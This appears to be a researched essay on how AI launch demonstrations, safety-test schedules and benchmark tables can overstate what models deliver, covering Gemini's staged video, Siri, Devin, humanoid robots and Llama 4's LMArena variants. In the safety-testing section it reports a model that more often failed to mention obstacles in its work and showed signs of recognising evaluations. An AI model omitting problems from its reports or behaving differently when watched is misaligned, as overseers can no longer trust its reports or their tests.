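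Slashdot's *Bill Gates Predicts 'The Age of AI Has Begun'* quotes Gates's account of the challenge, which he had expected to keep the company busy for two or three years. GPT-4 got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and answered six open-ended ones. An outside expert gave it a 5, the highest possible grade. Gates called it the most important advance in technology since the graphical user interface.

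This demonstration was better than most. The sceptic chose the task before seeing the system, as Google's founders did with their ten routes, and an AP exam covers a year's course, so OpenAI could not prepare by perfecting a single answer. The main weakness is that exam questions and sample answers are widely available, so a model trained on many of them may do better on the exam than on unfamiliar biology. After the exam, Gates's group asked GPT-4 what to say to a father with a sick child, which was harder to prepare for but also much harder to mark.

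It is less certain how far Gates's request changed OpenAI's research. The company may have needed a special effort to pass the exam, which would have redirected engineers towards one visitor's idea of intelligence, or it may have been building a general model that would have passed anyway. The speed of the result fits either explanation. If GPT-4 improved much more in biology than in subjects nobody had asked about, that would suggest OpenAI had worked towards the exam.

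### Medals and monthly users

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. That December The Information published a story headlined "How OpenAI's Focus on Winning Medals Hurt ChatGPT". The charge, like Kanade's, is that a company had put its effort into a public feat at the expense of its product.

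OpenAI's IMO gold medal took little direct staff time. Three people worked on it for two months, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. One of them, Sheryl Hsu, said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* that everything they did also had to be useful for building better models for customers. A colleague's statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* gives her claim some support. The colleague said the same training system helped produce ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer.

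Six months of one person's time could not have noticeably damaged ChatGPT. If the desire to win medals did harm it, it must have done so through larger decisions, such as how to divide computing power between models that reason for a long time about hard problems and the quick answers most users want. There were other reasons for those decisions too, since long reasoning also made models much better at programming, which customers pay for.

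Outsiders could learn less from the medal than the publicity suggested. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had managed. The contest happened to have almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, where a new ability would have shown up. That was bad luck, and nobody at OpenAI or Google chose the problems. But a company that had organised its year around the contest would have learned little about its own progress.

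Some former employees made nearly the opposite complaint about OpenAI. In December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT, after Google released a stronger model. In *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, one former employee describes a "crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, and another says it was very hard to get resources for other kinds of research. Both are unnamed, and people who leave a company tend to judge it harshly. Their complaint can be true even if the pursuit of medals hurt ChatGPT, because contests and quarterly releases both have deadlines and both take priority over research that may take five years to produce results.

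### Launch dates and safety tests

Safety testing before a launch is unusually easy to cut short. It comes last, so every earlier delay takes time from it, and users can't see whether it took a week or six months. A company also knows to the day how late its launch is, but can only guess at the faults its testers would have found with more time.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams, but said it had not cut corners. The early invitation shows that the planners expected the launch to go ahead, but it doesn't prove that the result of the tests was already decided.

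The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that staff and outside testers, who used to get months to test a new model, were now getting days. They had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one tester said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

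Automation could make up for some of the testing time lost to a shorter schedule, depending on how much it speeds up the work. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a dangerous ability, with the same chance of finding it every day. They would find it about 95% of the time in six months, but only about 11% of the time in one week. If automation let them do ten days' work in one, they would find it in a week about 69% of the time, and would still miss it nearly a third of the time. For a week of testing to match six months, testing would have to become about 26 times faster.

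Automation speeds up known tests by that much or more, because a program can send a model thousands of questions overnight. Automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for, which are the most likely to take a person two months to find.

Short tests can still catch faults in time to act on them. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it said in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model had more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. The company had added instructions to its coding product that substantially reduced these omissions. But the model's system card, the safety report published with it, also found more signs that it knew when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). If a model behaves differently during tests, running the same tests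 for longer will not reveal the difference, and testers need time to design tests it is less likely to recognise.

Companies can move their launch dates. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. That is a fair measure of its effect on the race between companies but not of its effect on testing, because six weeks is a long time for a team used to having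 one week.

Amodei also said that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait addresses risk from internal use, which a later launch date does not. A company can use a model internally for months before the public sees it, so some of the risk begins before the launch, and possibly before the launch tests. Axios reported the same week, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

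### Telling help from harm

A deadline can make separate research groups combine their work when years of meetings haven't. Strategic Computing's vision groups had different hardware, languages and habits, and nobody knew which of their programs would work together until someone had to put them in one vehicle. The Air Force officers in charge of another Strategic Computing project, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, wrote in 1991 that building the whole system had exposed many gaps in the technology. The assistant never entered service, but researchers had learned from its demonstrations which problems to work on next.

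Managers can find out whether a demonstration is helping by testing the system on something the demonstration leaves out, a test Martin's subcontractor would have failed. Before the team starts preparing, they could set aside a second route or set of tasks and have someone outside the team measure performance on both the rehearsed set and the new one every month. If performance rises on both, the preparation is improving the product, but if it rises only on the rehearsed one, the team is just fitting the system to the demonstration.

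Code that engineers wrote for a demonstration was probably worth writing anyway if it is still running a year later, and was mostly wasted effort if they deleted it after the event. The faults they find during rehearsals can be sorted in a similar way, by whether the team repaired the fault, which helps every future user, or changed the script to avoid it, which helps only the presenter. An ordinary bug tracker would record which the team did.

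Schedule changes allow a cleaner comparison, because dates often move for reasons unrelated to how well the work is going. DARPA created something like a natural experiment when it added the May 1985 demonstration, perhaps for the sake of Congress. Records of how Martin's engineers spent their hours before and after that decision would show what work the extra demonstration displaced. Companies hold similar records for every launch they moved up to answer a competitor.

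For safety tests, the most useful figures would be how long each model was tested, how many serious faults were found before and after release, and how many times a test result has delayed a launch. The number of delays is the hardest to embellish. Testers who have delayed several launches have some power over the schedule. If they have never delayed one, either the models were always ready on time or the developer would have kept to the date whatever the tests found, and an outsider can't tell which.

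## How do AI launch videos compare with what users get?

In several well-known AI cases since 2023, software makers delivered roughly what their launch videos showed, but often years later than viewers had reason to expect. Makers of humanoid robots mostly haven't yet delivered what their videos showed.

| Launch | What the audience saw | How the maker produced it | What the maker disclosed | What users had by late 2026 |
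|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini, December 2023 | A model chatting about live video | Still images and typed prompts, with voices added later | Shorter delays and answers, plus some prompts in a linked blog post | Live conversation about what a phone's camera sees |
| Apple's Siri, June 2024 | An assistant that searches a user's emails and messages and acts inside apps | A film of software that Apple says worked | That the features would come later | The features, in English and in some countries |
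| Cognition's Devin, March 2024 | An agent doing a paid programming job | An edited recording of a real run | A benchmark score of about 14% | Far more capable coding agents |
| Tesla's Optimus, October 2024 | Robots serving drinks and talking to guests | People controlled some of the robots' actions remotely | Very little | No Optimus on sale |
| Cursor's browser, January 2026 | A web browser written by AI agents | About a week of work by many agents | The code, and that the browser "kind of" worked | An experiment, not a product |
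| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model with unusual hacking ability | Anthropic's own testing | That only selected organisations would get access | A similar model with safeguards |

### The Gemini video

Google introduced its Gemini models with a video called "Hands-on with Gemini". In it, a person draws a duck, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures under a camera, and a voice comments almost immediately. The video had a million views within about a day, according to TechCrunch.

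The conversation in Google's Gemini demo video never took place. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that Google filmed the hands first, then gave Gemini still frames from the footage along with typed prompts. Google's researchers picked the best exchanges and added the voices, according to an Ars Technica article that Assembly reprinted. Google admitted only to reducing delays and shortening answers, in a footnote quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The video's description linked to a blog post with many of the real prompts, but viewers had to expand the description to find the link.

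In that post, *How it's Made* (2023), Google's Alexander Chen describes how much help the model got. In the video, a hand silently makes gestures and the voice guesses that the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. When Chen gave Gemini pictures of the gestures one at a time, it described the fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. To get the answer in the video, he showed it the pictures together and typed a hint that this was a game.

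The model had similar help in other exchanges. The voice in the video asks whether sketches of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order, but the typed prompt also told the model to consider the distance from the Sun. Google said the voiceover consisted of real excerpts from the prompts, which was broadly true here, but the excerpt left out the hint. For the cup trick, Chen explained how to keep track of the ball and worked through two swaps before asking about a third. He wrote that Gemini sometimes got it wrong. Google also supplied the rules and sample answers for a geography game that seemed to be the model's own idea, as the BBC pointed out in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

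Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google Assistant and the chatbot Bard, defended the video at a conference five days after its release. She said that "the video is completely real" and that the prompts and responses were real too (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). TechCrunch called the video fake but accepted that Gemini seemed to have produced the responses. But viewers were impressed because the model appeared to follow events live and without hints, and Google created that appearance by editing the video.

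Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind defended the video differently, saying it illustrated what experiences built with Gemini "could look like". That would make it a concept film, which is hard to reconcile with "completely real". Vinyals also published prompts that omitted the hint about the Sun but told Gemini it was an expert on planets, and Gemini still ordered the planets correctly. It may therefore have needed a little less help than Chen's post suggests. TechCrunch wrote that nobody would have objected if Google had called the video a stylised representation at the start.

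People who tried Bard after watching the video got a weaker model. Bard ran on Gemini Pro, which Robison put at roughly the level of GPT-3.5. The answers in the video probably came from Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet released.

The gap has since closed. In June 2026, Tom's Guide's *I saw the new Siri AI in action at WWDC* found Apple's camera features less robust than Google's Gemini Live, which can hold a real-time conversation about whatever the camera shows. In 2023, according to the Ars Technica article, processing images with a large model took so much computing that real-time video was largely impractical. Google had probably shown something it couldn't yet offer to anyone.

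### Apple's new Siri

At its developers' conference in June 2024, Apple presented a more personal Siri that could find information in a user's emails, messages and photos and carry out tasks inside apps. It advertised these features when it launched the iPhone 16 that September. In March 2025, Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought, in a statement reproduced in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025). *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Apple also withdrew advertisements that had been running for several months.

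Gruber based his charge that this was only a concept video on his own press briefing and on what others had seen. Apple had not demonstrated the features to any journalist, and Apple insiders he spoke to had never seen them working, 9to5Mac reported. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, rejected the charge in June 2025, saying that Apple had been "filming real working software", according to MacRumors' *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'* (2025).

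Both men may have been right about the facts. heise online's *Apple software boss* reports Federighi as saying that Apple had a first version ready just before the conference and expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. Apple then spent months improving that version before deciding that its underlying design was too limited and switching to a second one. Software that worked only some of the time would have been enough to make the film. Its unreliability would also explain why Apple didn't show the features to journalists, who might have asked to see them again. Apple hasn't published how often the first version worked in June 2024, which would settle much of the argument.

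The new Siri reached iPhones in September 2026, about 27 months after Apple showed it. Apple's examples included finding a restaurant recommendation in a friend's message or a hotel confirmation number in an old email (Apple, 2026).

Reviewers found that the new Siri did most of what Apple had shown. D. Griffin Jones repeated the demonstrations from Apple's 2026 keynote with his own data, and nearly all of them worked (*I tested the new Siri AI against Apple's claims*, 2026). Wirth judged an early test version "effectively on par" with what Apple showed in 2024, despite plenty of misunderstandings and bugs (*We Tried The New Siri Beta*, 2026). When he asked about his Japanese homework, Siri found the answer by translating his conversation with his tutor. After the public release, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests and was impressed, according to *Here are 100+ things Siri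 AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026).

Apple could not have prepared for these reviewers' homework or messages, so the tests are good evidence that the features work outside a film studio. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because trying many different requests doesn't show how often the same request will succeed.

Apple correctly predicted in its 2024 film what Siri would do, but the finished product doesn't make the film better evidence than it was. Apple abandoned the version it says it filmed and built the models behind the new Siri with technology from Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*.

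Many customers didn't get the new Siri in September. It supported only English, and Apple did not offer it in China or on iPhones in the European Union at launch.

American buyers had sued Apple over the delay. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million. People who bought an iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max or any iPhone 16 between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025 can claim until 21 December 2026, according to Scribner's *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95* (2026). A court will hold a final hearing in February 2027. In November, lawyers estimated that claimants would receive at least $61 per phone, MacRumors reported. These phones can run the new Siri, so the buyers eventually got what Apple had advertised, but some had waited more than two years.

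### Coding agents

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the first AI software engineer. One video showed it taking on a paid job from the freelancing site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the video and found that Devin had not done what the customer asked and that some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written itself.

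Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI later tried Devin on 20 tasks of their own. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), they reported 14 failures, three successes and three unclear results. They once asked Devin to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support. Devin spent more than a day trying, and invented features the service did not have. They could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks Devin would complete successfully.

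Three successes in 20 is 15%, though with so few tasks the true rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. At launch, Cognition itself had reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of a sample of real software problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. The two rates are close partly by luck, because the tasks were different. Even so, a customer who read the score instead of watching the video would have had roughly the right expectations.

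Answer.AI's trial is a poor guide to coding agents in late 2026. That September, Eric Lu of Cognition used Devin to set a public record for factoring RSA challenge numbers, which test how large a code-breaking problem people can solve. Lu factored an 862-bit number, beating the 829-bit record that had stood since 2020, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Lu works for Devin's maker, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors, so it hardly matters how many attempts it took. Agents are still inconsistent on more ordinary work, as Li and colleagues found with their office tasks.

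Cursor, which makes programming software, made a more ambitious claim in January 2026, saying that AI agents had worked for close to a week on a web browser and written more than a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser's rendering engine, which draws web pages, was built from scratch and that the browser "kind of" worked.

Cursor had published the code, so outsiders could inspect it immediately. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), a programmer reported that the code did not compile, so nobody could run it as published. Other readers objected to the phrase "from scratch" because the browser used existing components, including parts of Servo, an open-source browser engine.

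Cursor responded within days by repairing the code and adding instructions. The software developer Simon Willison then got the browser running and found that it displayed real web pages legibly, with obvious glitches. The agents had produced a crude but working browser, which was close to what Truell's caveat had described and well short of what many people would infer from a million lines of code. Because Cursor had published the code, outsiders could settle in days the kind of question that people argued about for two years with Siri.

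Agents have since taken on other large programs. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that by October 2026, AI had written mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products, and hobbyists were using it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games. The games suit agents especially well because an agent can test its copy against the original.

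### Humanoid robots

At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. Musk told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and would walk among them, according to Understanding AI. Bloomberg reported a few days later that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots walked on their own. In one guest's video, a voice from a robot acknowledges that a human is assisting it.

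Musk was right that the robots were not a recording. But guests who heard him would naturally have assumed that the robots were acting on their own, and he gave them no reason to doubt it.

The start-up 1X disclosed more when it launched its home robot, NEO, in October 2025. According to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the reviewer Marques Brownlee said that 1X had labelled two scenes in which NEO acted by itself, answering the door and putting away dishes. Viewers had to work out that a person was controlling the robot in the other scenes. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, an operator in another room controlled it with a virtual-reality headset.

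Teleoperation can be a sensible stage in development, because recordings of a person steering the robot become training data. 1X's Bernt Børnich said he hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. That October, NEO still needed a remote operator for most tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). 1X's page describes NEO as autonomous "by default", with staff available to guide it through chores it hasn't been trained to do, which is consistent with the article only if NEO hasn't been trained to do most chores.

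On 28 October 2026 Token Runner examined ten videos from six robot makers, looking for any statement that the robot was acting alone. Three videos, all from Figure, had one, and AGIBOT had partly labelled a fourth. Five had no statement, and Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X, because it had no captions. Three of the five unlabelled videos came from Boston Dynamics, so the count reflects a few companies' habits more than the industry's. The count also covers only what makers wrote, which could be wrong, and some of the unlabelled robots may have been acting alone.

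Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said that most humanoids people see are either controlled remotely by people or limited to very specific paths and chores, according to the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*.

Even an accurate label would leave out the number of takes. In October 2026 Unitree released a video of its new H2-X robot kicking in a car door and doing a flip off a platform about four metres high. The next day an H2-X failed a side flip at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Neither the video nor the single fall shows how often the robot succeeds.

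In September 2026, Figure reported that training its robot on videos of people had raised its success rate from 9% to 56% in 30 homes it had never been in. Figure counted an attempt as a failure if someone had to intervene for safety. These are the company's own measurements, but they are much more informative than a video. Even at 9%, the robot would have about a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes, so Figure could probably have filmed a good video. After the improvement, the robot would still complete ten tasks in a row only about 0.3% of the time.

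Another start-up, Physical Intelligence, showcased a model that nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, apparently without training for that task. MIT Technology Review reported that the company later found a few relevant examples in the training data, which could explain how well the robot did.

### Which gaps closed?

Most of the gaps that closed were in products that makers could improve by giving them a better AI model. Apple did this with Siri, and a coding agent such as Devin improves when its underlying model does. Robot makers have no comparable shortcut yet. MIT Technology Review reported that the most advanced robots can perform complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail on anything outside their training data. Researchers disagree about whether more data will solve this. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, whose robots move bins, estimated that robots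 would need another ten years to do useful work in homes.

The software cases probably make launch videos look like better predictors of the final product than they usually are. Google and Apple could afford to keep working for years on something that had embarrassed them, and AI models were improving unusually fast. A start-up that runs out of money after its launch video leaves no product for reviewers to compare with the video.

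Later improvements that close the gap also don't help people who already acted on the video. A company that replaced programmers with Devin in 2024 would have been left with an agent that failed most of the tasks Answer.AI gave it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's showcase of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly held up. The company said the model was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that it would not release it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software. The restriction was a reasonable precaution if the claim was true, but it was also good publicity and made the claim hard for most outsiders to test.

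In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. A long list of discoveries is hard to interpret because it depends on how much computing the developer used and where it looked, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with equal effort.

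In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public got a product that was deliberately less useful for hacking than the one in the showcase. Better technology alone will not close this gap, because Anthropic would have to decide to remove the safeguards.

The benefit to software security has been slower to appear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, only about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers.

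That is weak support for any claim that Glasswing has already made software much safer, but it isn't strong evidence that the model is bad at finding flaws. Maintainers have to check each report, then write and release a fix, and the ledger may lag behind their work. The share of reports that maintainers confirmed as real flaws would better test the model, and the share they fixed within three months would better test the programme.

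## How are benchmark results selected for a launch?

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) with those of a few competitors. The table is easier to check than a video, because outsiders can often run the same tests on the released model. But the company chooses what to include, so it can make the model look better than it is without misreporting any scores.

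### Four choices

The company first chooses which benchmarks to show. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the overall ability of 179 models and used it to predict their scores on 38 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. A company can exploit such differences even when its model is no better overall. If two models each win ten of twenty benchmarks, each company can publish only the ten its own model won.

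The second choice is which version of the model to score. A company may have dozens of candidates by the end of development, and the highest-scoring one may not be the one it releases.

Third, the company chooses the test settings, such as the computing budget, the number of attempts, the prompts and the tools. Even small details of marking can affect scores. In April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this raised Meta's new Llama 4 Scout model from 36 to 43 on the firm's combined index, while the larger Maverick gained only one point, although neither model had changed.

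The fourth choice is which rivals to include. In its launch post for Llama 4, Meta said that a larger model, Behemoth, had beaten Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Meta left out the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had already released. It had a reasonable excuse, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons at length before answering and Behemoth did not. But a customer who wanted the best model for science would have needed that comparison. Behemoth was still in training, so nobody outside Meta could check the claim.

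How a benchmark's questions are chosen can also make some rivals look weaker. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, kept only questions that five particular models had failed. Suppose two models can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and their failures are unrelated. If the organisers keep only the questions the first model failed, it will score zero and the second will score 50%, though they are equally good. Real models tend to fail many of the same questions, so the distortion is smaller, but a new model still gets an unearned advantage over the five used as filters.

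### Contamination is a different fault

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions get into a model's training data, so the model may remember answers instead of working them out. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are published. Wohnig and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, 57% of the time, well above chance.

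If a model would normally answer 60% of questions correctly but has memorised a fifth of the test, it will score about 68%. Even if the company reports that score honestly, with ordinary settings and alongside all its other results, the score still partly measures memorisation.

Selection and contamination require different checks. If a company ran a test ten times and published the best result, an outsider who repeats the test will usually get a lower score. Repeating the test won't expose contamination, because a model trained on the answers will score well again, so an outsider would need new questions of the same difficulty. Companies accused of one fault sometimes respond by denying the other, as happened with Llama 4.

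### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for one of the models, Maverick, on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena). The score put Maverick in second place. Visitors to the website type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

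Meta's post attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. In the fuller statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena promised to update its policies and test the downloadable version.

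The downloadable version came 32nd, according to The Decoder. That rank probably understates how good it was, because the scores were close together and the same ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 above popular Claude models. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, which is respectable but some way from second-best in the world.

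*Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, from heise online, notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not say that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. A reader could easily have taken "experimental" to mean that Maverick was new.

Meta told The Verge that it was experimenting with different versions, an answer heise online called somewhat evasive. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. According to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, he said "we would never do that" and attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that had not yet set up the models properly. Both statements may be true, and faulty set-ups may even have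 lowered the downloadable model's LMArena ranking. But his denial of contamination did not address LMArena's complaint that Meta had advertised a different model's score.

In January 2026, as he was leaving to launch his own start-up, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit," according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the same interview for the claim that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

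LeCun was critical of Meta's management by then, and his quoted remarks don't specify which benchmarks he meant. The experimental Maverick on LMArena fits his description. If Meta did the same elsewhere in its launch table, the table combined the best results of several models, and users could not have gotten all of those results from any one model.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had many versions to choose from. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 contests from LMArena between January and March 2025 and tried to identify the makers of the unreleased models in them. They found 27 variants from Meta, all tested in March, and ten from Google, plus another 16 from Meta on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

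LMArena let companies test these variants privately and did not require them to publish every score. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained by picking the highest-scoring variant. They tried to estimate the possible gain with a simulation and two experiments.

The simulation is the weaker evidence. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary, and that they chose this figure arbitrarily. The objection is fair, since doubling the assumed spread would double the gain.

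For the first experiment, the researchers submitted the same model to LMArena twice without saying so. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that enters many variants and keeps the best benefits from this noise.

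The experiment also allows a rough estimate of how much Meta could have gained by luck. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 11 if these are 95% margins. If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high, by the same reasoning as for the best of ten scores. With this much noise, that is about 22 points, enough to make a model appear to win 53% of contests against an equal.

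LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates are broadly compatible, because noise shrinks as votes accumulate. Neither gain is large enough to account for a fall from second place to 32nd unless the models' scores were very close together.

Luck accounts for less of the gain if the variants differ in quality. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points and the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20. The highest of 27 scores will be about 45 points above the average variant's true rating, with about 36 of those points reflecting a better model and about 9 reflecting luck. If all 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would make the highest score about 20 points too high.

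The second experiment gives some idea of how much real candidates' scores vary. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of another model, both of which they had considered good enough for the final round of selection. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of this gap was probably noise too, since the margins of error overlapped.

LMArena argued that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is right if the company releases the variant that won and if voters' preferences match what its customers need. Meta met neither condition well. It released a different version from the experimental Maverick it had entered, which was tuned to please voters, partly through length and formatting. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second place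 to fifth.

LMArena initially replied to the paper that it published scores only for models that companies release publicly. This reply disappointed Willison, because a company could still test dozens of models and publish only the winner's score. The experimental Maverick was also an exception to LMArena's rule, because it was publicly ranked but people couldn't download it.

Further votes correct for luck. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 unbiased votes should cut the excess to about 5.5. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. This is sensible because the score is most inflated on launch day, when journalists and customers are most likely to read it. Singh and colleagues also wanted LMArena to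 limit the number of private variants and permanently publish every score.

The two sides also disagreed about fairness. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as its system could handle. Many of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers disclosed their connection to Cohere and said that it had entered private variants only for their experiments. A company that enters one model is at a disadvantage against a rival that enters 27, even if the policy allowed it to enter as many.

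Private testing also gives companies more of the questions that LMArena's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of LMArena data and compared them with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions taken from the site. The copy trained without LMArena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy trained with 70% won 49.9%. They scored 66.5% and 65.9% respectively on MMLU, so the LMArena data seems to have improved the model's performance on LMArena's questions but not its general knowledge.

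LMArena objected that an AI model had judged these answers, so the result might not apply to its human voters. It still illustrates a practice that falls between contamination and honest improvement. A company can prepare a model for a particular kind of test without showing it the actual questions, much as a school can drill its pupils on past papers. On LMArena, this practice is harder to distinguish from contamination, because about 7% of the questions visitors asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

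### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over test settings concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems by Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than 2%. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI used a lot of computing power for its headline result, and possibly better supporting software. It tested o3 on 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. OpenAI also adjusted the model before release to make it faster and more practical for everyday use. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since it would rarely produce a difference of more than seven or eight percentage points with that many problems.

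OpenAI's December chart had included a lower score for o3, close to what Epoch later found, so the company had disclosed that the result depended on the settings. But the higher number made the headlines. A mathematician with an important problem and a large budget might reasonably care most about the 25%, but the 10% was a much better guide for someone paying for ordinary access.

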